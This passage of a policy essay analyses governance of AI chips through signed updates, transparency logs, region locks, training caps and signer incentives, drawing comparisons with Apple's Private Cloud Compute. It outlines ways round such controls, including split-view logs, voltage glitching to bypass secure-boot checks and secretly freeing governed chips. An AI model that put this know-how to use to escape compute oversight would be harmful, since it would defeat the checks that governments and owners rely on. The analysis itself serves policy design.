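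### Two files with the same version number

The authority could also sign two files, both called version 8. One raises the cap for A, B, C and E, and the other, sent only to D, leaves it unchanged. Both have enough valid signatures and a higher version number than 7, so both pass the chips' checks. D's chips cannot detect that another version 8 exists.

The standard defence is a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but cannot alter without leaving evidence. The operator regularly signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries in the log and one hash computed from all of them. As on Buterin's ledger, a few intermediate hashes prove that a file is in the log. A similar short proof shows that the log at a new checkpoint begins with every entry from an old one, unchanged and in the same order. If chips rejected files that were not in the log, D could read the log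 and find the other version 8.

A dishonest operator could show D one log and everyone else another, which is called a split view. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes the usual remedy, in which independent parties called witnesses check that each checkpoint extends the last one before countersigning it. If a chip requires m countersignatures from w witnesses, two conflicting logs can both pass only if at least 2m − w witnesses have signed both. However, a higher m also lets fewer witnesses block every update by refusing to sign.

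| Countersignatures required | Witnesses who must sign both logs for a split view to work | Witnesses who can block all updates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

According to transparency.dev, misuse of a witness's key is much harder to detect than misuse of a log's key, because witnesses keep no history of the checkpoints they have signed. One project therefore keeps witness keys in custom hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest a simpler check for a different list, the table of chips' public keys. Each party that monitors manufacturing would publish its own copy, and outsiders could compare the copies.

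A log reveals when two files share a version number but doesn't prevent it, since the authority could openly list both. Prevention would need a structure that holds exactly one hash for each version number, so that a second version 8 could not be added. This is harder when chip models need different firmware, because the log would then need one entry per model, and the authority could write stricter firmware for a model that only D uses. It would help to split each update into a code file specific to each model and a rules file identical for all models.

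### The nearest system in use

The closest existing system is Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in June 2024, which protects people's data when their AI requests are too demanding for their phones. One of its five design requirements is "non-targetability", which means an attacker should not be able to target one chosen user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system, which Apple would probably notice. This includes attackers who have physically broken into some of Apple's servers.

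Such an attacker would want the system to send the chosen user's requests to a compromised server, so Apple tries to keep everything that routes requests from learning whose they are. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone identifies itself to an Apple service, which checks that it may use the system and issues a long-lived token.
2. The phone presents this token to a different Apple service and receives a batch of one-time tokens. It connects through a relay, a server that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
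3. The phone asks for servers and gets a short list of those most likely to be free. It checks that each has a valid certificate and runs software that appears in Apple's public log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through the relay with a one-time token.
5. A gateway checks the token, and one of the servers answers the request and deletes it.

The tokens would identify the phone if Apple could recognise them later, so Apple uses blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show the method. Suppose the public modulus is 55, the public exponent is 3 and Apple's secret exponent is 27. The phone wants a signature on the token 3, so it picks a random number, 2, and sends 3 × 2³ = 24. Apple raises 24 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and returns the remainder, 29. The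 phone multiplies 29 by 28, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 42. This cancels the random number, because 2 × 28 leaves a remainder of 1. Anyone can check that 42 is a valid signature on 3, because 42³ leaves a remainder of 3. Apple has handled only 24 and 29, so it can't connect the finished token to the phone that asked for it.

Apple calls the spreading of requests over servers "target diffusion". If 20 servers out of 10,000 could read each request, for example, an attacker with one server could read about one request in 500 and could not choose whose requests those were. Apple says outsiders can use statistics to audit how servers are chosen. The relay is a weak point if its operator cooperates with Apple. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, names Fastly and Cloudflare as the companies that run the relay and notes that either could help Apple identify a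 user and route that user to a compromised server.

### What carries over to chips

Of the protections in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the software log carries over best to AI chips. Apple puts a measurement (a cryptographic hash) of every release in an append-only log, and phones send data only to servers running logged releases. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders list the releases and check the log's consistency. But Apple can take up to 90 days to publish the software itself. That delay would be a problem for chip owners, who need the complete files to install an update, so a log of chip updates would have to contain them.

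Target diffusion can also be used at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer as random a selection of chips as possible, so that nobody could steer a sabotaged batch to one buyer. They would also test about one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one chip from a sabotaged batch of 1,000. If someone had put a different set of keys in all 50,000 of D's chips, the chance that the sample missed them all would be about 2 in 10^22. Target diffusion doesn't work after delivery, because D's work always runs on D's chips, whereas a phone user's requests go to different servers each time.

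Blind signatures would help less. An authority could issue blind-signed operating licences, so that it knew D had received 50,000 but not which chip used which licence. Because the licences would not be tied to particular chips, D could buy spare ones from B if the authority refused to issue it any. The hidden chips that Aarne and Petrie worry about could also run on spare licences.

The authority would still learn who was asking for licences. Apple's first step requires the phone to identify itself, and a chip owner would similarly have to prove how many chips it owned before receiving licences. The size of the request would also reveal the owner or narrow the possibilities, since only A would ask for 400,000 licences and a request for 50,000 could only come from D or E. The invented fleet has just five owners, each with buildings that anyone can find on a map, so an owner would be much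 harder to hide than one of Apple's hundreds of millions of users.

The two systems also guard against different harms. Apple wants to stop an attacker from reading one person's data, whereas D fears losing the use of its chips. Private Cloud Compute doesn't stop Apple from refusing service, and Apple does cut off individual tokens, without needing to know whose they are. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a token could stop working for one to two months after heavy use, in one case after 400 consecutive requests in a day.

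Apple also has full control over each of its own servers, because a server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that specific server. This is reasonable when Apple owns the servers and the user needs protection, but a governed chip belongs to the party who needs protection. Copying Apple's signing arrangements would therefore give the update authority the per-device power that uniform rules are meant to remove.

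### What outsiders found

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones and confirmed that it follows the published protocol. They then altered the stored tokens to test what Apple's servers would accept. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The servers also accepted long-lived tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros, although Apple's published source code contains a check for this. Each one-time token could also be linked to the long-lived token behind it. Apple limits the danger by giving the information needed to link them only to the server that handles the request, but an attacker who broke into that server could learn which requests belonged together.

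None of these flaws let the researchers pick out a named user, but they show that a system can differ from its published code in ways that reading that code would not reveal. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. Outsiders also can't reproduce the files Apple ships by compiling the published source, so they have to examine the finished software directly.

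Chip owners would be in a better position than phone users to run tests. Dittmar and colleagues could only probe Apple's servers from a distance, whereas D has the chips in its own building and could load a rejected signature or an expired file to see how they respond. But these tests might miss a flaw that appears only under rare conditions, and the tamper-proof enclosure would prevent D from looking inside.

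In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia AI chips and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps all five requirements and adds an append-only ledger of the hardware in Google's part of the fleet. For components that could leak user data, proof of which software is running must rest on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. In Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe open-source software for the host machines and say the platform helps meet three of the requirements. Non-targetability is not one of them, perhaps because it depends mostly on Apple's tokens and relays.

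The extension is the better precedent for governed chips, because one company's rules now apply to machines in another company's buildings. The independent vendors limit hidden tampering, but Apple alone still decides which software its devices will trust. Aarne and Petrie consider going further by putting two security processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device down if their outputs differ. This would prevent either bloc from secretly loosening the rules on its own chips. But a bloc that could make its processor misbehave on D's chips could shut them down.

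### Region locks and anonymous pings

A region lock puts a chip into a restricted mode unless it shows it is in a permitted place. The chip sends a random number to a landmark server, which signs the number and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after 2 milliseconds proves the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay a signal, which makes the chip appear further away, but can't make it arrive early.

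Region locks may apply the same rule to every chip, but Petrie and colleagues still class them as discretionary powers because whoever controls the landmarks decides which places are permitted and which pings to answer. With the anonymous pings they suggest, a chip would measure the delay on its own and could then sign a statement that it was "in an allowable area" without revealing anything more precise.

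Anonymous pings protect D only if the landmark has to answer them, since an authority could otherwise refuse them. Petrie and colleagues note that a landmark could itself be a flexHEG device, which suggests one way to ensure that it answers. Its firmware could be fixed to answer every well-formed ping, and D could check that firmware remotely. The operator could still unplug the landmark, but this would also cut off every other chip that relied on it.

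Even without the chip's identity, the message would still show the sender's internet address, and D's data centre probably has a well-known block of them. The operator could discard everything from that block before it reached the landmark's processor. A relay like Apple's would hide the address but make the distance estimate less precise. If the relay added half a millisecond, a chip 300 kilometres away would appear to be up to 375 kilometres away, which is acceptable for a country-level check. The relay would also have to carry other owners' pings, because if D had the only governed chips in the region, the operator could guess whose pings they were.

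Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting chips trust landmarks from several states, so that no single state could disable a chip by ignoring it. But physics limits the choice of states, because a distant landmark can show only roughly where a chip is. A landmark in Tokyo, about 5,300 kilometres from Singapore, could show at best that a chip in Singapore was within that distance of Tokyo, which would not rule out Beijing or Shanghai. If the lock exists to keep chips out of China, D needs several friendly landmarks near the chip, and the local government may have influence over all of them.

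A landmark that broadcast signed time signals to everyone could not single out an owner by refusing their pings. The chip would compare the time in the signal with its own clock, and a signal that left one millisecond ago would place the chip within 300 kilometres of the landmark. But the clock would have to be accurate to about a millisecond, and ordinary quartz clocks can drift by a second or more in a day. The chip could not correct its clock from the broadcasts, because an owner could set it wrong by delaying them, so this design would need a far better clock inside the enclosure.

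### A court order for one phone

In 2016 the US government asked a court to make Apple produce signed software for a single device. The FBI had recovered an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

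Her order suggested that Apple could write a version of its software without the erase function and the delays between guesses, and sign it so that the phone would accept it. Apple would also build the phone's unique identifier into the file, so that the file would load only on that phone.

The identifier made the request look modest, and the government stressed that the order concerned one phone. Apple asked the court to withdraw the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that other investigators would make the same demand once the method existed. In a brief of 10 March, the government said it had not asked for Apple's source code and signing key because it thought Apple would find that "less palatable", but suggested that handing them over might be an alternative.

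The court never decided whether the order was lawful. On 28 March the government reported that it had got into the phone without Apple's help and asked the judge to cancel the order. A month earlier, in a drug case in Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein had refused a similar request to make Apple unlock a phone.

An update authority that signs files for individual chips would be in Apple's position. A government could order it to sign a file that stops D's 50,000 chips and point out that the file affects nobody else. If chips accepted only files that work on every chip, complying with the same order would require a file that could stop the whole fleet. A judge would have to weigh the harm to A, B, C and E, and the authority could truthfully say that it had no narrower way to comply.

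A transparency log would also make secret orders harder to carry out, because chips would reject a file until it appeared in public, even if a court had ordered the signers to say nothing. Requiring signatures from different countries helps too, because a court can compel only the signers within its reach. If chips require three signatures from three countries, one court order yields only one of them. This protection is lost if any one signature is enough to make a file valid.

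### Pressure outside the chip

A government with authority over D's building can shut D down without using the chips. It can order D's managers to stop operating, seize the machines or tell the power company to disconnect the site. At 700 watts each, D's chips alone draw about 35 megawatts, so the data centre would be hard to hide or to run on spare generators. D's defences are the ordinary legal ones of a right to a hearing, courts that can reverse the order, and compensation, and a uniform chip rule does not add to them.

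Limits on updates therefore protect D mainly from governments that can't reach it physically. Suppose D's data centre is in Malaysia and the United States has captured the update authority. A per-device licence would let US officials stop the chips remotely, without involving a Malaysian court. Under uniform rules, they would have to persuade the Malaysian government to act, which would take longer and give D a chance to object.

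They could also pressure D in other ways, such as by threatening its banks or largest customers, or by barring the chipmaker from supplying spare parts. D's existing chips would keep running, but D would have to replace them eventually, and the same government could refuse an export licence for the new ones. It could also supply D's rivals with chips that have no limits.

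## What is lost when updates cannot target or tighten?

Suppose D really has done something dangerous. It failed a safety audit and is training a large model anyway, in a country whose police will not act. With per-device licences, the update authority could stop only D's 50,000 chips. With Buterin's weekly signal, it would have to withhold the signature from all five owners, which would also stop 950,000 chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

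### Stopping everyone to stop one owner

The shortest possible halt is a week, in which D would lose 8.4 million chip-hours and the other owners 160 million. D's chips would start again with everyone else's when the signers resumed, so the halt would have to last until somebody dealt with D in another way. If that took five weeks, the other owners would lose about 800 million chip-hours.

D could reasonably expect no government to accept this loss, so the threat of a halt would hardly deter D. The threat is more credible against A, which owns 40% of the fleet.

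The authority could limit the harm to other owners without naming D. If uniform rules can have any content, it could lower the training cap for everyone. That would block D's run and similar runs by A, B or C, but all the chips could still serve customers. Aarne and Petrie mention another option, in which signers keep a veto over the chips used for AI research while the chips that serve customers follow a baseline ruleset that forbids research. If 30% of every owner's chips were research chips, a halt aimed at D would idle 285,000 of the other owners' chips instead of 950,000. But neither measure helps if D's offence is renting its chips to a banned customer whose jobs look like everyone else's.

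### Remedies outside the chip

Courts, inspectors and export officials could partly replace a targeted shutdown if they act before D finishes training. At 2 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, D could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that once a dangerous model exists, it is prohibitively difficult to verify that its developer has deleted every copy. He notes that a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A remedy that takes a month could therefore come too late.

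A government order can work within hours if the company obeys. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using them. The order was marked 5:21 p.m., according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), and less than seven hours later Montti (2026) reported the suspension in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*.

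The order also affected far more people than its wording covered. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off for nearly three weeks. A remedy outside the chip can thus harm bystanders, just as a fleet-wide signal does, when the company carrying it out can't separate the targets from everyone else.

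Courts are slower. In March 2026 the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company brought two legal challenges. An appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the label, while a federal judge in the other case paused it. The main suit was still going in July, according to News Anyway. Anthropic was the one asking the courts to act, but a regulator who needed a court's permission to stop D might wait just as long.

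Inspectors could have D's chips disconnected and confirm that they have no power. Barnett describes this as a last resort for states that don't trust chip monitoring. Disconnecting the chips might take a day, but the host country first has to let the inspectors in, and Barnett expects some states to keep them out of military data centres.

Cutting off D's supply of new chips is the slowest remedy. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Even then, D's chips would still work, though they would have fallen behind its rivals'. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after three years the same 50,000 chips could train models that would once have taken 27 times as much computation.

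These remedies could replace most of the power to target D when D is in a country that will cooperate. The loss from uniform updates is greatest when the owner is out of reach or unknown, as with smuggled chips or the missing chips problem.

### A training cap weakens by itself

Governments can still lower a cap for everyone under uniform rules, but not under a ratchet, which only lets updates loosen rules. A fixed cap on computation becomes less strict every year as the computation needed for a given capability falls. If that amount falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of 10^26 operations allows models that would once have needed 10^26 × g^t. After two years, the cap allows models that would once have needed 9 × 10^26 operations if g is 3, or 3.6 × 10^27 if g is 6.

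Nobody knows g precisely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

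Comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama, each trained with a single recipe, keeps the effect of better algorithms out of the estimate of k. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Small differences in k change g greatly. The Llama 2 family, with a k of 0.20, gives a g of about 4, and Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives about 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Using only the models with the best algorithms of their time, they got a central estimate of 9 and a range of 3 to 40.

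Other estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. That figure comes from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, so it doesn't measure training directly. The paper also cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the computation required for training halved every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year. Barnett quotes estimates from 3 to 60.

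| Yearly fall in computation needed (g) | What a 10^26 cap admits after two years, in original terms | Cap that would still exclude the same models | Time until the cap admits ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 64 months |
| 3 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

These projections assume that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress so far has mostly favoured large runs. In its extreme case, new algorithms help only while there is enough computation to use them, so capabilities would eventually stop improving if training runs stopped growing. Erosion under a fixed cap could then be much slower than in the table. But the paper points out that researchers may have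 developed algorithms for large runs because their runs kept growing. A lasting cap might lead them to work on small runs instead, in which case the erosion would continue.

A fixed cap would still hold developers back a lot. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that computation for the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 5 each year. After two years, developers without a cap would have 25 times as much computation as well as better algorithms. If algorithms improve by a factor of g = 3 each year, that is equivalent to 225 times the original computation, compared with 9 times under the cap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this. It found that computation for the top models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, which far exceeded the contribution of better methods. It also found that the least computation needed for a given test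 score has fallen rapidly, which weakens a fixed cap.

### Starting with a margin

An authority that could only loosen its limits might set a stricter cap at the start to allow for erosion. Suppose it wants a cap that will still exclude, four years from now, everything that a 10^26-operation cap excludes today. If g is 3, the cap has to start at 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which D's cluster could perform in about three and a half hours. If g is 6, it has to start at 7.7 × 10^22 operations, which the cluster could perform in about 13 minutes.

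The two starting points differ by a factor of 16, and the authority would have to choose between them without knowing g. It could later raise a cap that was too strict, but it could never lower one that was too loose. A cautious authority would therefore start with the strict cap, and owners would face tighter limits from the first day because of its uncertainty.

The ability to tighten the rules wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Aarne and Petrie note that chips made before the scheme began will cause the same erosion, because governments can't feasibly control them. A baseline ruleset has this weakness too. A cluster of 1,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in a month. If g is 6, the same number of operations two years from now would be equivalent to 1.9 × 10^26 today. The small cluster guaranteed to every owner could then train a model in a month that the original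 cap was meant to prevent.

Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict research that makes training more efficient, in addition to lowering the cap. He thinks some such restrictions are probably necessary for any restraint that lasts longer than a few months, and suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. If the cap could only rise, governments would have to rely on these restrictions even more. So a limit meant to protect chip owners from abuse could lead to closer surveillance of researchers.

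### Flaws that only the owner can fix

Restricting updates also restricts repairs. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a flaw in an irrevocable fallback version without the users' cooperation, a drawback it shares with voluntary updates. In 2025 and 2026, researchers kept finding serious flaws in secure hardware already in use, some of which software updates could not fix. Petrie and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could justifiably trust such a system to be essentially flawless before it has been widely used.

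How much this matters depends on who the flaw harms. If a bug lets thieves copy D's models, D will install the patch even if it also blocks some permitted work. But if the counter for the training cap resets to zero whenever a cluster restarts in a certain way, D could train a model of any size by restarting every few days, and would have no reason to fix the flaw.

A ratchet would protect this bug the same way it protects a right. A chip that checked updates strictly would reject the patch, and one that combined its old and new rulesets would keep using the faulty counter. The authority's other options would be to pay D to install the patch or have a government order D to do it.

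Such a flaw could also do far more damage than erosion. If g is 6, erosion would make the cap allow 36 times as much after two years, whereas the faulty counter would remove the cap at once for every owner who knew about it. The code that counts and blocks work is therefore the most important to test before sale, ahead of the code that protects the owner's secrets.

### Making owners install stricter rules

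Any compromise that lets an authority tighten limits has to make unwilling owners install the new rules. That brings back expiry, which lets the authority stop chips by withholding a signed message.

The risk would be smallest if the whole fleet received the same message. For instance, each chip might require a checkpoint from the transparency log that was less than 30 days old and listed the latest version number. A chip without a fresh checkpoint, or with an older ruleset, would fall back on the baseline. Anyone who withheld the checkpoints would then restrict all the chips at once, and every owner would keep its baseline. This would at least stop a faction from using the installation requirement against D alone.

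### Tightening within preset bounds

The simplest compromise would let the cap move in both directions, for all owners together, between a floor and a ceiling that no update can change. With a floor of 10^24 operations, the authority could start the cap at 10^26 and lower it as algorithms improve. The cap would reach the floor after a little over four years if g is 3, or about two and a half years if g is 6. After that, further improvements in algorithms would weaken it. Quarterly updates would be frequent enough, because the cap would loosen by only 32% between updates at the lower rate and 57% at the higher one.

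A leader can abuse the power to tighten a cap by using it to stop others from catching up. Suppose A trains a model with 10^26 operations and then persuades the authority to lower the cap to 10^25. A can keep selling its model, because the cap limits only training, but B, C, D and E can't train one to match it. The lower cap applies to everyone and has a legitimate justification, since better algorithms really do require a lower cap. D would struggle to prove that A had any other motive.

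A speed limit would make this harder. If the chips accepted cuts of no more than a factor of 3 a year, owners would have time to finish runs they had already planned. But if g turned out to be 6, the cap would still admit four times as much after two years as it did originally. The authority would also have to wait about two years to make a ninefold cut, even if it had just discovered a danger.

### Tightening that lapses

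A restriction could instead end automatically. The chip would keep its permanent ruleset, which updates could only loosen, and accept a second, temporary one for up to 90 days. While both were in force, it would run only jobs that both allowed. If the signers did not renew the temporary ruleset, the earlier limits would return, as they do under the binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues describe. Disagreement among the signers would therefore lift the added restriction, whereas under ordinary expiry it stops the chips from working.

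The chip's clock would have to be secure against being slowed down or sped up, because an owner whose licence is about to expire would want it to run slowly, while an owner under a temporary ban would want it to run fast. If the chip counted only its running hours, the ban would last longer on chips that were often switched off.

Making restrictions temporary protects owners from permanent harm but leaves them open to a delay at a bad moment. If D planned a three-month training run that would put it ahead of A, a single 90-day ban on large jobs could be enough to save A's lead. The signers could also keep renewing the ban, and eight renewals would make it last more than two years. Chips could limit temporary restrictions to, say, 180 days in any year, but the cap would return to its old level for the other half of the year, and developers would schedule their largest runs for those months.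 Temporary rules are much better suited to emergencies, such as the discovery that a common training method is dangerous, than to steady erosion.

### A forced channel for security patches

Another compromise would force owners to install repairs but leave new restrictions voluntary. Somebody would have to decide which updates count as repairs, because a chip can't distinguish a patch for the faulty counter from a new, stricter way of counting. Both make the chip block jobs that it used to run.

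The authority could publish each flaw with an example job that the written ruleset forbids but chips still run. Outside reviewers could confirm that the job runs on an unpatched chip. Chips could also hold a fixed list of ordinary jobs and reject any patch that stopped one of them. These checks would catch crude abuse, but a faction could still add a restriction that affected none of the listed jobs, such as the one on clusters of 40,000 to 60,000 chips.

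The channel therefore lets the authority present a restriction as a security measure, and honest people may disagree about which it is. In the Fable 5 case, the government issued an order after Amazon researchers found a way round some of the model's safeguards. The order applied only to Anthropic's models, though Anthropic replied that several other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software weaknesses and write similar attack code. Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic added a filter that, by its own account, blocked the technique in more than 99% of tests. The government may well have acted in good faith, but a chip authority could use the same kind of reason to push a restriction through a channel meant for repairs.

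The update channel would be safer if it could change only the code that protects keys, checks signatures and keeps time, and not the code that counts operations. Owners would lose very little control. But a forced update still could not fix the most damaging flaw for safety, a counter that fails to count.

### More signatures for larger changes

An authority with seven signers might turn Petrie and Aarne's idea of graded signature requirements into a scale like this one.

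| Change | Signatures required | Signers who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap for everyone | 3 of 7 | 5 |
| Lower the cap for everyone, within the bounds | 5 of 7 | 3 |
| Change the rules in any other way that applies to everyone | 6 of 7 | 2 |
| Stop a named owner for 30 days | 7 of 7 | 1 |

A chip can easily apply the first two rows, because it only has to compare the new number with the old one. But it should measure a cut against the cap of a year earlier. If it measured each cut against the previous cap, a group with five signatures could lower the cap by a factor of 3 five times in a month, a 243-fold reduction in total.

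If a cut needs five of seven signatures, three reluctant signers can block one that the other four think essential. Those three might be the countries whose companies are about to start the largest training runs. The same scale also makes abuse possible again by any five signers who agree, although the bounds limit how much harm they can do.

The last row would remove most of the drawbacks of uniform updates. If all seven signers agreed, D's chips would stop and the other 950,000 would keep running. The signers would have to publish the order in the log, and it would lapse after 30 days unless all seven signed again. D's lawyers would therefore have an order to contest and a date by which the signers had to justify it. But the chips would again have to read their own identities and accept a file aimed at one owner, and an owner from a country with no signer would have nobody to veto the order.

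## Would the limit hold against those who have the keys?

Requiring extra signatures protects owners only while the signers disagree. If a faction led by A controls every signer, D is safe only if shutting down the whole fleet would hurt the faction too much and the faction can't remove the limit and stop only D.

### The price of stopping everyone

Under an all-or-nothing signal such as Buterin's, A can stop D's chips only by stopping its own. Let S be the number of target chips that stop, and F the number of governed chips that belong to the faction and its allies. Let g be the value to the faction of idling one target chip for a week, divided by the value of a week's work from one of its own. A shutdown pays if

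g × S > F.

To stop D's 50,000 chips, A has to idle 400,000, so g must be above 8. With per-device licences, A would idle none of its own chips, so F would be zero and any gain would be enough.

| Faction | Target | Faction's chips idled | Target's chips idled | Shutdown pays if g exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | 400,000 | 50,000 | 8 |
| A and B | D | 700,000 | 50,000 | 14 |
| E | D | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
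| A | B, C, D and E | 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.67 |
| D | A | 50,000 | 400,000 | 0.125 |

The shared loss protects small owners from large ones far better than it protects large owners from small ones. If D captured the signers, it would lose one chip-week for every eight that A lost. A country with few AI chips and a powerful rival might gladly accept that trade.

For an ordinary commercial motive, g is probably low, because A's chips are off during the halt too and A can't take over D's customers. But the halt could do D lasting damage if D has less money in reserve than A. Suppose D has borrowed to buy its chips and can survive three weeks without income, while A can survive a year. In a five-week halt, A would lose 2 million chip-weeks and D would go bankrupt. If A then got D's 50,000 chips for almost no money, they would make up the loss in 40 weeks. g could also be far above 8 if A's government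 believes that D is about to give a hostile state a decisive weapon.

The signers may have nothing to lose from a halt, since in Buterin's proposal they are international bodies, which own few AI chips or none. The prospect of a halt therefore wouldn't deter an official from giving in to bribery or blackmail. It would deter whoever is bribing or blackmailing the official, but only if they own governed chips.

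The inequality also leaves out how the other owners would react. If A stopped D with per-device licences, D might be the only one to complain. A general halt would also idle 550,000 chips belonging to B, C and E, whose governments would have strong reason to find out who ordered it. Their reaction may deter A more than the lost computing does, unless A can pass the halt off as a safety measure.

### Chips outside the scheme

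Buterin expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and an army could avoid his scheme by using chips that lack the module. Suppose an army has 100,000 of these chips, separate from the governed fleet of 1,000,000. A halt would remove 91% of all computing power, which is within the 90 to 99% cut that *d/acc* aims for, but the only chips still running would be the army's.

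A might also get chips exempted, as a company that works closely with the military. Let X be the number of its exempt chips and m the proportional rise in their value while other chips are off. A shutdown then pays if

g × S + m × X > F.

The table shows what A would need to make stopping D worthwhile.

| A's exempt chips (X) | A's governed chips (F) | Least g if exempt chips gain no value | Least g if they gain 50% |
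|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 300,000 | 100,000 | 2 | None needed |
| 400,000 | 0 | Any gain | None needed |

In the third row, the halt turns off 70% of the fleet, so a 50% rise in the value of the remaining chips is a modest assumption. Each week, A would gain the equivalent of 150,000 chip-weeks and lose 100,000, so it would profit from the halt even if it had no quarrel with D.

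Besides chips exempted by law, any chip made before the scheme started lacks the module, and long-established owners have the most of them. If 320,000 of A's chips are old and D's data centre is new, A would need a g of only 1.6. The deterrent would therefore be weakest in the scheme's first years.

Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of existing chips from chipmakers' records, then recalling some of them to add the governing hardware. Inspectors would check that nobody was gathering the rest into large clusters, and intelligence agencies would look for unexplained new buildings on satellite images. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, which they think are too few and too scattered for anyone to stockpile unnoticed. They expect the census to cover nearly all data-centre chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them. But they concede that nobody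 could prove that a government has no secret data centre, partly because the government could make companies falsify their records.

An owner might also free its governed chips in secret. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, causing an unprotected chip to accept the new firmware. Designers can defend against this by repeating the check and comparing the results. If A had a reliable way to bypass the check, its chips would count towards X while its rivals believed they counted towards F.

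### A better hostage, a worse brake

A collective switch also gives a blackmailer more to threaten. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, a faction that could stop only D's chips would threaten it with a loss of $16.8 million a week. Someone who could withhold the weekly signature would threaten all five owners with a combined loss of $336 million a week, and could make demands of all their governments at once. The threat is most believable from someone who has no governed chips and so would lose nothing by carrying it out.

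Aarne and Petrie call this holding "the entire system hostage", but they note that some people might welcome the leverage, because a weaker party could use it to insist on a fairer share of AI's benefits or on more safety. If AI development puts all of humanity at risk, it may be reasonable to require every major party's consent. Owners would have to accept that a signer could use the same power out of greed as well as caution.

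The harm done by halting the whole fleet discourages proper use of the power as well as abuse. Let p be the probability that D's training run will cause a disaster, H the harm that stopping it would prevent, and C the harm the halt would cause. The authority should act if p × H > C. Stopping the fleet idles twenty times as many chips as stopping D alone, so p has to be twenty times higher. An authority that would stop D alone at a 2% risk would need a 40% risk to stop everyone. If it would stop D alone only at a risk above 5%, even certainty about D would not justify a general halt.

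In the emergency Buterin has in mind, the danger comes from AI development everywhere, so stopping only D would achieve little and the collective switch would be the right tool. But using it would still be disruptive, and more so each year as hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI, so the signers might hesitate until the warning signs were unmistakable.

If research chips were 30% of every owner's fleet, confining the signal to them would make both an emergency halt and an attempt by A to interrupt D's training 70% cheaper.

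A scheduled test, in which the signers withheld permission for one day each year, might help a little. Owners would lose about 0.3% of their computing time and learn how to restart safely, and inspectors could see which data centres were still drawing full power.

### Fixing the limit in the chip

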